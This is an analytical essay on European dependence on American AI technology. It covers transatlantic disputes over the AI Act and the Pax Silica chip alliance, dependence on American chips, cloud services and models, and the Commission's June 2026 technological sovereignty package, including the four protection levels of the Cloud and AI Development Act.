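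A reasonable argument supports the complaint. The AI Act applies to Mistral as well as to OpenAI, but American companies make most of the strongest models, so the heaviest duties fall mainly on them, whatever the legislators intended. Staff who write risk assessments for Brussels are not building models, and a Chinese competitor that stays out of the European market does not have to write them. If AI is a race with China, as the administration believes, slowing American companies also weakens the countries that rely on the United States for protection, including most of the EU.

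The administration also applies this argument at home. According to the German Marshall Fund's account of AI safety policy, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York has an almost identical law. The order makes it harder to dismiss the complaint about Europe as mere protectionism, but the state laws show that many American legislators see a need for such duties.

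The claim that competition with China comes first is harder to reconcile with the administration's actions. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which are close to the cutting edge, in return for a 25% fee. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology and bring in revenue that American companies need to stay ahead. Calcara and Meyers think it is impossible to know how far China would have got without the restrictions, so neither side can prove its case.

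Meanwhile, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed softening its own law through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Calcara and Meyers describe a one-year delay to most of the AI Act's rules on deploying AI, and more guidance to limit the effect on innovation. The delayed rules mostly concern AI in sensitive settings, such as selecting job applicants. The Commission left the duties of general-purpose model developers in place, along with the code of practice that helps them comply. The EU institutions reached political agreement on the package in May 2026.

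Brussels may have been giving way to Washington. The proposal came less than three months after the tariff threat, and both the US government and American industry had criticised the Act. Calcara and Meyers expect commitments made to avoid higher US tariffs to keep shaping European AI policy. Another possible explanation is that the Commission was responding to European firms. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, and the EU was itself worried about falling behind.

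The package fits the second reading better. The delay gives a German bank that screens loan applicants with AI more time, but OpenAI and Anthropic still faced the AI Office's new powers in August 2026. Lutnick made the demand about steel five days after the proposal, so the package had evidently not satisfied Washington. Still, American companies also sell many of the systems covered by the postponed rules, and both sides of the Atlantic were pressing the Commission for the same thing. If only one side had done so, the Commission might well have acted more slowly or postponed less.

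### Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries seeking to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States signed the founding declaration with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU attended only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

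The EU's absence from Pax Silica was awkward for both sides because ASML, one of the most important companies in the supply chain, is Dutch. It dominates the production of the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. The Netherlands nevertheless hesitated to join an American-led initiative that bypassed the EU, while Sweden and Finland joined on their own. Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* described the EU's absence as a further sign of the transatlantic rift.

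The Commission wanted to join Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU. According to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, the member states' representatives did not authorise negotiations on 27 March 2026 because France would have voted against. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, reports that France presented the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. Several member states also wanted to know how the group related to the G7 and whether it could interfere with European export controls and the screening of foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and argued that the EU should present a united front to the United States.

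The Commission settled the matter by confirming, after consulting the State Department, that the declaration was not legally binding and left the EU's regulatory autonomy intact, and by promising to seek guidance from the Council before Pax Silica meetings. Ambassadors were due to approve membership on 3 June, the day the Commission presented its plans for technological sovereignty. Later that month Roberto Viola signed for the EU at the State Department, and Germany and the Netherlands signed too, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complained that the European Parliament had held no debate and that nobody had published an impact assessment. Both omissions are normal for a non-binding political declaration, but the criticism becomes more serious if the group's work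 later influences European law.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, justified it to the *Financial Times* by arguing that groups such as the G7 and the G20 are poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, and that "digital sovereignty" can lead countries to spend money on inefficient copies of what already exists. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents EU membership as a contribution to sovereignty. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes a similar disagreement in Europe. Supporters think that the EU cannot make enough advanced chips alone and can influence the rules better from inside the group, while critics think that it has accepted an American-defined technology stack in exchange for a place in the discussions.

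November 2026 gave a first indication of how much influence the seat provides. By then Pax Silica had grown to at least 25 signatories, and Washington wanted to widen it into a general pact on economic security. Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* sets out the European objections. Some governments, with the withdrawn chip rule of 2025 in mind, thought terms such as "sensitive technologies" were so vague that Washington could introduce restrictions and ask its allies to follow. The Commission wanted a note explaining that "superintelligence", Trump's preferred term, meant artificial intelligence in the EU, since that is what the AI Act defines. Another concern was that a proposed working group on innovation-friendly regulation would be used to press for changes to European law.

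On 11 November the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate. Four days later, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. The text, as printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), still covers a very wide range of technologies, including materials, software and knowledge, and its five proposed working groups include the one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Immediately after the signing, Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reported that the EU was expected to sign within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The EU could not hold up the declaration by withholding its signature while it negotiated, but it lost little by waiting, since the declaration is not binding and provides no money.

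### Three barriers, tested against events

In April 2026, when the EU was still outside Pax Silica, Calcara and Meyers thought a grand agreement on AI and security was unachievable for the time being. They named three barriers: American policy was unpredictable, the EU had no united position on China, and Washington gave too little weight to its allies' interests.

American export policy was erratic in 2025. In April the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it allowed them again, reportedly for a 15% fee. In September it extended export controls to companies majority-owned by firms already on its restricted list. China responded by limiting exports of rare earths, which also hurt European manufacturers. After Trump met Xi Jinping in October, both governments suspended their measures. The EU had no part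 in that deal. In November Trump declared that Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would be reserved for American companies, less than three months after the EU had announced its intention to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The administration did consistently maintain controls on many Chinese companies and complain about European digital rules, so European officials could anticipate the subject of future disputes.

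The second barrier is real but explains only part of the difficulty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU and the United States agreed that Russia was an adversary, drew up a common list of goods to withhold from it and coordinated their sanctions. Nothing comparable exists for China, and some member states deny that the Commission has any role in export controls. But the dispute that delayed Pax Silica in the spring of 2026 was mainly about the United States, because France objected to depending on it and Germany wanted unity in dealing with it. A common European policy on China would not have answered the French objection. The delay lasted about two months, which suggests that such divisions slow the EU down without always stopping it.

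The evidence for the third barrier is more mixed than the diagnosis implies. The Biden administration put loyal allies in the second tier for access to chips, and its successor removed the rule with little reference to them, so the neglect continued under a new president. But American officials did give the EU the assurances it requested before joining Pax Silica. Washington conceded little by doing so, because the assurances only confirmed that the declaration was non-binding. The European objections in November concerned the substance, and the signed text largely reflected what Washington had wanted.

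The three barriers do not include European regulation, the barrier American officials raised most often. Calcara and Meyers discuss it only briefly because their subject is national security and export controls. The administration, however, treated these subjects as connected. Lutnick tied digital rules to steel, and the first of the working groups proposed in San Francisco concerns regulation.

Their practical proposals are modest. They suggest regular talks, joint planning for AI security risks and a small, informal group on export controls that would share information about diverted chips. They also see a chance to cooperate on older types of chip, whose manufacturers on both sides fear a flood of Chinese products. For the longer term, they argue that Washington will not accommodate Europe out of goodwill and that the EU must develop technologies that others cannot do without.

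ASML is the best existing example of such a technology, but it also shows the limits of this strategy, because Europe's strongest source of leverage depends partly on American permission. Despite ASML's opposition, Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exports of the company's most advanced machines to China. It later reportedly proposed using a rule that lets the United States control foreign products made with American technology, unless the Dutch tightened their own restrictions.

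## What Europe depends on, and the arguments over what to do about it

ASML is an exception. At most other layers of the AI stack, Europe buys from American companies or from Asian ones that use American technology. Such trade is normal and usually benefits both sides, but it becomes a political problem when the supplier or its government can use it to coerce the customer.

### How dependence becomes a weapon

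Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They were disagreeing with earlier scholars, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected global trade and communication to spread power around because each country would depend on the others for something.

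The state also needs laws and institutions at home that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies had laws that let them demand information and cut other states off, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, Washington could demand information from American companies, but in 2019 it had no way to make them cut other states off from the network.

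AI services are closer to the financial case. A few companies supply most of the market, and Washington can direct them through sanctions and export controls, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models from foreign users. The theory explains where this power comes from but not how often a government will use it against allies.

The threat of losing a foreign service can be enough to put pressure on a country that depends on it. In *Get over your X*, a plan for the European Council on Foreign Relations, Giorgos Verdi recalls that American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network during talks over the country's minerals. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink at the front, so the threat was serious even though the service stayed on.

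### Chips

*European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), reports that the EU imports about 90% of its advanced semiconductors. It also cites McKinsey estimates that Europe designs less than 2% of the logic chips used for AI and has less than 1% of the world's capacity to make the advanced types. By contrast, European companies hold 80% to 90% of the market for the machines that print the finest circuits.

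A government can refuse an export licence or set a quota, as the withdrawn US rule of January 2025 would have done. It could also allow only weaker versions to be exported. In the plan for ECFR, Verdi notes that Trump has talked of selling China Nvidia chips "enhanced in a negative way" and has said that allies will get a downgraded version of the F-47 fighter jet. Neither remark was about chips for Europe, but an export licence could easily limit Europe to weaker chips.

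Europe would need longer to replace its chip suppliers than its suppliers at any other layer. New factories need cleanrooms that take years to build, and existing production lines are full. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take about 60% of the output of the most advanced lines at Taiwan's TSMC in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The EU's first Chips Act aimed for a 20% share of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors expects about 11%. Verdi estimates that creating a meaningful chip design industry would take five to ten years.

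### Cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. Synergy says this share has been roughly stable since 2022, while Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues put it at 13%. The large American companies sell everything from storage to AI tools, but European providers usually offer only part of the range, so a customer who moves to them may need several suppliers to replace one.

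The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Moving data to Europe therefore does not remove the panopticon effect, in which American authorities gain access to information through American companies. Under EU data protection law, such orders are enforceable only if they rest on an international agreement. A provider ordered to hand over data stored in Frankfurt may therefore have to break either American or European law.

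US sanctions can cut people in Europe off from American services, because American companies may not serve anyone on the sanctions list without a licence. In February 2025 Trump signed a sanctions order against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and in May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address. Microsoft's president says the company did not cut off services to the court. Both claims could be true, since Microsoft could have cancelled Khan's email while continuing to serve the court as an institution.

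Whole countries have lost software this way too. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela to comply with a US order. A temporary licence later allowed it to restore service. A supplier could also stop security updates, which would be less visible. The customer's systems would keep running, but with known flaws that criminals could exploit.

Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues estimate that a company needs at least 6 to 15 months to change cloud provider, depending on its size. It has to move its data, rebuild the connections between its programs and retrain its staff. EU law now limits contract terms that obstruct switching, but companies still have to do this work. A company that started only after losing access to its provider could be without important systems for most of a year.

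### Models

Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earns 30% of generative AI revenue in Europe, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 20% and Google 15%. The companies publish little about their European sales, so this rough estimate assumes that Europe follows the global pattern. Because it measures revenue, it also leaves out free models that businesses run on their own machines. Governments are customers too. According to ECFR's plan, Estonia and Greece commissioned OpenAI to bring its models into their education systems, and the European Parliament uses Anthropic's Claude for its archives.

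Besides ending access, a developer can change a model's price or behaviour without notice. But a model is technically easier to replace than a cloud service. Some companies, such as the German start-up Langdock, sell software that connects an application to several models, so customers can switch between them.

The problem is finding an equally good model to switch to. A second American model protects a customer if the first one's developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but not if the US government restricts access to both. Open-weight models avoid that risk, but they are weaker than the best closed ones.

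### Applications: the case of Lovable

About 80% of what European companies spend on software and cloud services goes to American vendors. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues cite the consultancy Asterès's estimate of the total, €264 billion a year, or around 1.5% of the EU's GDP. They also report price rises of about 10% a year, which customers accept because switching is expensive. Many European politicians and investors nevertheless see applications as Europe's best opportunity in AI, because a company can build a product on someone else's model without spending billions to develop its own.

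The Swedish company Lovable, founded in Stockholm in 2023, lets people create a website or app by describing it in a chat. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, report that it has raised $540 million and reached a valuation of $6.6 billion. But Lovable relies on models from Anthropic and Google to write the code.

In April 2026, images posted on X appeared to show that Anthropic had built an app builder into its chat service, which would compete directly with Lovable. Weeks later, Anthropic launched a product for lawyers, competing with legal start-ups that also use its models. Anthropic also replaced a flat rate with usage-based charges, which unsettled companies that build on its models. Application companies pay for every request their customers make, so when a model provider raises its prices, their profit falls at once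 unless they can pass the cost on.

Lovable can use Google's models instead, which gives it some bargaining power. On 4 June it announced a closer partnership with Google Cloud that should increase its use of the service fivefold. But Google's investment fund CapitalG led Lovable's latest funding round, and Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, Lovable's other supplier.

Kaltheuner and Saari do not show that Lovable has lost customers to Anthropic, so the case is evidence of a risk but not yet of harm. Unlike the risks at the lower layers, this one can arise without any government acting. Anthropic had ordinary commercial reasons to enter its customer's market, and a transatlantic agreement on access to models would not have stopped it.

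### The case for building more in Europe

The best-known economic argument for European technology comes from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. His report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), gave three reasons for Europe to keep a foothold in the technology sector. Europe needs technological sovereignty in some areas, such as security and encryption. A weak technology sector also holds back innovation in other industries, including medicines, energy and defence. And AI was still developing, so European companies could still lead in parts of it, such as autonomous robotics, where Europe had about 22% of worldwide activity.

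heise online's *Draghi competition report* quotes Draghi's view that American companies had largely won the European cloud market, though he still proposed merging small European cloud providers and giving them more money. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, doubted that this would help, because these providers mainly lack the business software and other services that American companies sell along with computing power. Draghi also blamed high European electricity and property costs, but Bruegel pointed out that American companies pay the same costs when they build in Europe.

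Draghi was mainly concerned with growth. After Trump's return to office, European politicians increasingly justified the same kind of spending as a matter of security. A security strategy may put money where Europe is weakest, rather than where it could take the lead, as a growth strategy would. *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), warns that badly targeted support for alternatives to American services could take money away from new inventions.

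Verdi makes the security argument in a plan for ECFR. The plan opens with an imagined US order of November 2026 that lets the president limit foreign access to American digital services. The real order came five months earlier and covered much less. Verdi argues that European customers cannot count on American companies to protect them. Microsoft, for example, has promised to go to court if Washington tells it to shut down its European cloud services, but it is subject to American law. The EU is also unlikely to retaliate, since it relies on the United States for its defence. A new president might not help either, because Biden introduced the chip rule that divided the EU.

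Verdi proposes building "just enough" European technology, which should first run the most critical functions of the state, such as public administration and defence. Farming, education and tourism, where the risk is lower, could keep using American services. European companies would compete with American ones without having to replace them. This would be much cheaper than building a complete European stack, which Verdi also rejects.

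It is harder to say how much compute would be enough. The EU's planned AI gigafactories and France's data centres would provide about 2% of the world's compute by 2027. Verdi wants the EU to reach 5% within two to five years and 10% within ten, but gives no calculation linking these shares to what ministries, armies or power companies need. Running existing models for a government may take far less, but training a new frontier model may take more compute in one place than a 5% share spread across the EU would provide.

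Verdi's precedent is Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, which the EU built after making concessions to calm American objections. Galileo shows that Washington can come to accept a European alternative. But an accurate navigation system remains useful for many years, whereas an AI model that is good enough today may be far behind a year later.

### The case against shutting suppliers out

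Barczentewicz agrees that Europe should build more, but opposes keeping foreign suppliers out. In May 2026, before the Commission proposed its cloud law, he published a paper arguing against a demand by France and the heads of 25 European cloud companies to exclude providers subject to foreign law. He is a law professor and wrote the paper for the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies with interests on both sides of the question.

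He argues that European users would pay most of the cost of such a rule. SemiAnalysis ranks companies that rent out large clusters of AI chips, and only three headquartered in the EU made its top three tiers. One of them, Nebius, used to be part of the Russian company Yandex. Training a large model costs about 15% more in total on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one, mainly because of breakdowns and delays, but the difference for running a finished model is below 1%.

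Losing the best American models would cost much more. Barczentewicz cites an estimate that the productivity gains from using them can be five to ten times what customers pay. If this is roughly right, a European company that had to give them up would lose far more than Anthropic or OpenAI would lose in fees, while its competitors elsewhere would keep those gains.

He also doubts that European ownership would provide the legal protection its supporters expect. In September 2024 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to disclose subscriber data stored in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. OVHcloud appealed, and the case was still open in early 2026. The order shows that a foreign court can demand data from a European company too. It is less relevant to cut-offs, because a Canadian order for records does not stop OVHcloud from serving European customers.

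Less than a month after Barczentewicz published his paper, Washington itself cut off foreign users' access to two models. A general European ban would have removed many more, so his point about cost still holds. His advice on security looks weaker. He recommended that the EU stay in the American-led export control system, because access depends on how much Washington trusts a country, but the June order showed that allies could lose access too.

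Barczentewicz and Verdi both want simpler company law and more private investment, and neither proposes to keep American services out of the whole economy. They disagree mainly over public contracts. Verdi wants European companies to run sensitive government cloud services and wants purchase quotas to help them grow. Barczentewicz would leave stricter rules to individual countries and have the EU concentrate on things it can speed up, such as building permits and power connections for data centres.

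### The case that more spending can deepen dependence

*What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) disputes the usual assumption behind public support for AI companies, that having more of them will make Europe more independent. If a grant helps a company like Lovable grow, its new customers send more requests to American models, which mostly run in American data centres. The grant therefore also increases the sales of the suppliers that Europe wants to rely on less.

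The suppliers can also see which products succeed, then copy them or buy the companies that make them. Venture capital funds need to sell their shares within several years, so an offer from a large American company attracts them. Companies with their own models also have ties to large American companies. The German translation company DeepL has a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and Mistral develops models with Nvidia.

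Official statistics can obscure this dependence. Kaltheuner and Saari point to a Commission report that counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, with a combined value of €161 billion. The report classifies companies as European by where they are headquartered, so the figure does not show how much of their revenue goes to American suppliers.

Kaltheuner and Saari consider open-weight models the most serious objection to their argument. If these models become as good as closed ones, companies like Lovable could run them on machines of their choice. Kaltheuner and Saari reply that only a few developers release the largest open-weight models, that the licences are often restrictive, and that only a few organisations control the compute needed to run them. This reply is more convincing for future models than for existing ones, which companies can keep using.

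Their argument is also stronger on profit than on security, because the amount a company pays American suppliers doesn't determine how quickly it could leave them. It may pay little for a component it can't replace. Their analysis does not specify how much Europe should build, but a public fund could use it by asking applicants what share of their costs goes to foreign suppliers and how long switching would take.

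### The case for managing dependence

Tanner and colleagues consider full independence out of reach, since even the United States needs chips from Taiwan and minerals that China refines. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means reducing the most dangerous dependencies through partnerships, several suppliers and common technical standards. A government should ask four questions about each layer:

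- Would a disruption here hold up the rest of the stack?
- Can policy improve the country's position within about three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives to the present suppliers?
- If not, can contracts, extra suppliers or a different technical design reduce the risk?

Europe needs different approaches to chips and cloud services. A chip shortage would hold up everything else, but the EU can do little about advanced production within five years, so it needs partners and reserves. Cloud services are just as critical, but customers can switch to European providers in about a year. Tanner and colleagues also advise the EU to put its computing centres where energy is cheap, rather than in every member country, and not to rely on a single type of chip.

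Unlike Kaltheuner and Saari, they consider applications the layer where most countries can realistically exercise AI sovereignty, through software that fits a country's laws, languages and industries. The Lovable case suggests that such software gives users more choice but doesn't give its makers control over what the makers themselves buy. A company with exclusive hospital or factory data is in a better position than Lovable, whose main advantages are speed and popularity with users.

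Managed interdependence works best against accidents, shortages and price rises. It is less effective against a US government decision, because two American cloud providers can receive the same order on the same day. Tanner and colleagues concede that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025) suggests that Europe might invest first where a partner seems especially untrustworthy or the dependence is especially one-sided.

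### Sovereignty as insurance: an illustrative example

None of these authors wants complete independence, but they disagree about how much Europe should pay for protection. A simple calculation, using only invented figures, shows what that amount depends on.

A company pays an American provider €10 million a year for cloud services. A European provider offers the same services for 40% more, so switching costs an extra €4 million a year. If the American service were cut off, the company would lose €40 million before it could recover. Assume that the European service cannot be cut off in this way, and ignore the cost of moving. If *p* is the probability of a cut-off in any one year, the expected loss from staying is *p* × €40 million. Switching breaks even when this equals the extra €4 million:

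*p* = 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10, or 10% a year.

If the company thinks a cut-off is less likely than that, it should stay. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, but it is surely higher for a court that Washington has sanctioned than for a furniture maker.

Suppose the company could instead spend €1 million a year to keep copies of its data with a European provider and practise moving its most important systems, and that this would halve the damage to €20 million. This backup costs less on average than doing nothing if the yearly probability is above 5%, and less than switching completely if it is below 15%. At 10%, where the first calculation showed a tie, the backup costs an average of €3 million a year and the other two options cost €4 million each. This supports the case for managing dependence, at least for a company that can prepare well.

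A government has reasons to pay for more protection than a company would choose for itself. A company counts only its own losses. If a cut-off hit hospitals, banks and their suppliers together, the cost to society would exceed the sum of their separate estimates, because each would need the others in order to recover. A company also ignores the political value of being able to switch. If Europe can replace a service quickly, a threat to withdraw it is less effective in negotiations over tariffs or digital law.

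The calculation fails for frontier models because it assumes that the company can buy an equal service at a higher price. That is roughly true for ordinary storage and computing, but no European supplier sells a model as good as the best American ones, at any price.

Suppose a frontier model is worth €10 million a year to a company, and the best model that nobody can withdraw is worth €7 million. Switching now would cost the company €3 million a year. If it stays and loses access for a year, it can switch to the weaker model then, losing the same €3 million plus perhaps €1 million for the disruption. Switching early would save money only if the yearly probability of a cut-off were above 75%. For most companies, it makes more sense to keep the weaker model ready while using the stronger one. That limits the disruption but does not close the gap in quality, and no single customer could afford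 to fund a European model that did.

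## 3 June 2026: the European Technological Sovereignty Package

The package that the Commission presented on 3 June 2026 contains measures that would appeal to several sides of this debate. It would reserve the most sensitive government cloud contracts for European companies, much as Verdi had proposed. It would also speed up permits for data centres, which Barczentewicz wanted, and leave most private companies free to buy American services.

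The package consists of two draft laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and Chips Act 2.0), an open-source strategy, and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector. Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe could not depend on others for the technology that keeps hospitals running and power grids stable, in the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Henna Virkkunen told reporters that no outsider should hold a "kill switch" over essential European services, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026).

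### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

A public body that rents storage, computing power or software over the internet is buying a cloud service. The draft act would sort such services into four levels of protection. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the tests, of which these are the most important:

- Level 1: the provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps its equipment and the customer's data there, unless the customer wants otherwise. Technical support may come from abroad, under safeguards.
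- Level 2: staff and technical support must be in the EU too. A foreign-controlled provider must show that neither its parent company nor a foreign government can read the data, disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions that European law does not accept.
- Level 3: no foreign company or government may control the provider, and the staff involved must be EU citizens. The Commission can make exceptions for companies from approved countries.
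- Level 4: there are no exceptions for approved countries, and no foreign company or government may have effective control over how the software develops, including its maintenance and security repairs.

Under the Commission's proposal, a provider assesses itself for level 1. For the higher levels, it has to pay for an independent audit, with a review every year. The authority in the country where the provider has its head office then has 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other member states have another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. Levels 2 to 4 also require a European cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, which does not exist yet because the EU has not adopted the scheme ENISA has been drafting. Until it does, providers would have to rely on national certificates.

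None of the four levels covers hardware, so a service running on Nvidia chips could reach level 4. Europe imports most of its advanced chips, so if the levels did cover hardware, probably no service would reach level 4.

The exception at level 3 depends on six conditions. The EU must have decided that the foreign country protects personal data adequately, and the country must have an open cloud market and give European companies equal access to its public contracts. It must have no measures that conflict with EU rules on access to data, none that could force a provider to cut off a service or apply sanctions that European law does not accept, and none that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

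The United States would fail under its present laws. The CLOUD Act applies to data in Europe, American companies must obey US sanctions wherever they operate, and US export controls are designed to restrict access to advanced technology. A strict reading might also exclude friendlier countries, because many have their own sanctions and export controls. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while drafting the law, so it may intend a milder reading.

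### Which public bodies would have to use which level

Within a year of the law's entry into force, and then every two years, each member state would identify the public activities that matter for public order and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. These could include activities in critical sectors such as health and energy, as well as defence, policing, justice and border control. Public bodies would need at least level 1 for everything else. The Commission would supply the method and could overrule a country that chose an unsuitable level. It expects most public services will not need the highest levels.

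A public body whose current service does not meet the requirements would have up to 12 months to move to one that does. A large organisation may need longer, according to the estimate in the study for the European Parliament.

Buyers could be exempt from the rules if no recognised service can do the job, if a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring disproportionate costs. The draft limits these exceptions to justified, exceptional cases but doesn't define "disproportionate", so a hospital with a small budget and a ministry that prefers its present supplier might both use the cost exception.

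### One hospital tender at each level

Suppose a public hospital wants a new patient records system with an AI assistant that summarises each patient's history for the doctor. Three companies bid. The first is the European subsidiary of an American cloud company, which offers its own model from a data centre in Frankfurt. The second is a European cloud company that has licensed an American model and runs it on its own servers. The third is a European cloud company with a European model.

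| Level required | American subsidiary | European cloud, American model | European cloud, European model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can qualify | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| 2 | Depends on the audit | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| 3 | Excluded | Can qualify if the American developer has no part in running the service | Can qualify |
| 4 | Excluded | Unclear | Can qualify if no foreign company controls its software |

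The level the government chooses would largely determine which companies can win. If it does not consider the records a matter of public order, level 1 applies and all three companies can compete.

At level 2, the American subsidiary would have to convince an auditor that its parent company cannot read the records or switch off the service, even if the US government orders it to. To do so, the subsidiary might let a separate European company operate the data centre and let the hospital hold the encryption keys. The keys would protect stored records better than records the assistant is summarising, because it normally has to read those unencrypted.

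The annex leaves open whether such arrangements would be enough, but the proposal's preamble says that the "sovereign" cloud services launched so far do not solve the problem of foreign law. Auditors could therefore end up deciding how much of the sensitive public market American companies keep.

The bid that combines a European cloud with an American model reveals a gap in the framework. The levels apply to the cloud service that delivers an AI system, but the preamble expressly excludes the system and its underlying model. A European company could therefore offer an American model at level 3 if it ran the model itself. If it instead passed the doctor's requests to the developer's servers, the developer would be a subcontractor under foreign control, which level 3 forbids. The American model's eligibility at level 4 depends on whether a model counts as a software component, which the annex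 does not make clear.

The hospital could still lose the assistant even if it bought at level 3. If the US government ordered the developer to end the licence, the patient records would remain available on European servers, but the European company might have to stop using the model. An open-weight American model would carry less risk because the company could keep running its copy.

The wholly European bidder would also have to meet requirements for its software. From level 2 up, it would have to give the auditor a full list of its software and prepare to replace foreign components if their makers failed or their governments restricted them. At level 4, it would also have to show that no foreign company controls that software, which would be difficult for a provider that relies on an American database or operating system.

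### Points for European technology, and joint purchasing

Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders credit for strengthening Europe's technology supply chain, for example by using software or chips designed in the EU. The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this, and the draft states that the credit must not decide the contract. It could still decide a close contest. If an American bidder scored 90 points on everything else and 3 for European technology, and a European bidder scored 84 and 12, the European bidder would win by 96 to 93.

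The Commission could also buy on behalf of public bodies across the EU, many of which lack the expertise and purchasing power to get good terms from a large cloud company. It could negotiate a single framework contract for cloud services, software or AI systems, which hospitals and ministries in several countries could use, or it could buy wholesale and resell. At least two member states would have to sign an agreement before the Commission could start. Participation would be voluntary, and fees would cover the costs.

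Large joint orders could help European providers grow beyond their national markets, but American providers could still compete for any contract at level 1 and perhaps for some at level 2.

### Data centres

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" and examine its energy needs. The authorities would carry out the general environmental and planning checks for the whole zone and issue a basic permit in advance. Developers would need further permits only for anything the basic permit did not cover, and the authorities would have to issue these within 12 months of a complete application.

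The time limit may have less effect than intended, because the basic permit does not cover connection to the electricity grid. Euronews (2026) doubted that the limit would make much difference, since even modest facilities sometimes take years to build and the act would add new compliance work.

The rules for the zones do not favour European owners, and countries would have to allocate resources there on non-discriminatory terms. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore build much of the new capacity. Europe would then get more compute on its territory, but from companies that remain subject to American orders.

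Frontier AI projects that involve at least three member states could receive computing time. The EU would at least match what those countries contribute, if it has the capacity. The draft creates no separate fund for these projects or for the rest of its research programme, and refers to existing EU programmes instead.

### Chips Act 2.0 and the open-source strategy

Chips Act 2.0 would update the 2023 Chips Act, which looks set to miss its production target. The proposal aims to build capacity in cutting-edge chips, speed up permits and deepen cooperation with trusted partners, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). Großwald reports that it would also make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border projects.

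The Commission also wants chipmakers to work more closely with the industries that might buy from them, because a new factory or chip design is a poor investment without customers. The cloud act could create some of this demand. Bidders could earn points in tenders for using European chips, which would also help a data centre qualify as a "strategic project", a status that can bring public support. This might give a European designer of AI chips its first large orders, although it would probably still depend on factories in Asia to make the most advanced ones for some years.

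The open-source strategy promotes software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. For AI, its main benefit would be making it easier to switch suppliers. If a ministry builds its assistant from open components, another company can take it over without starting again, and outside experts can inspect the code for hidden ways to disrupt the system.

The cloud act would turn part of the strategy into law through a common catalogue of public-sector software and a network of expert offices. The article with "open source first" in its title would only require governments to encourage open-source software, taking into account security, cost and how well it works.

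### The objections and the Commission's answers

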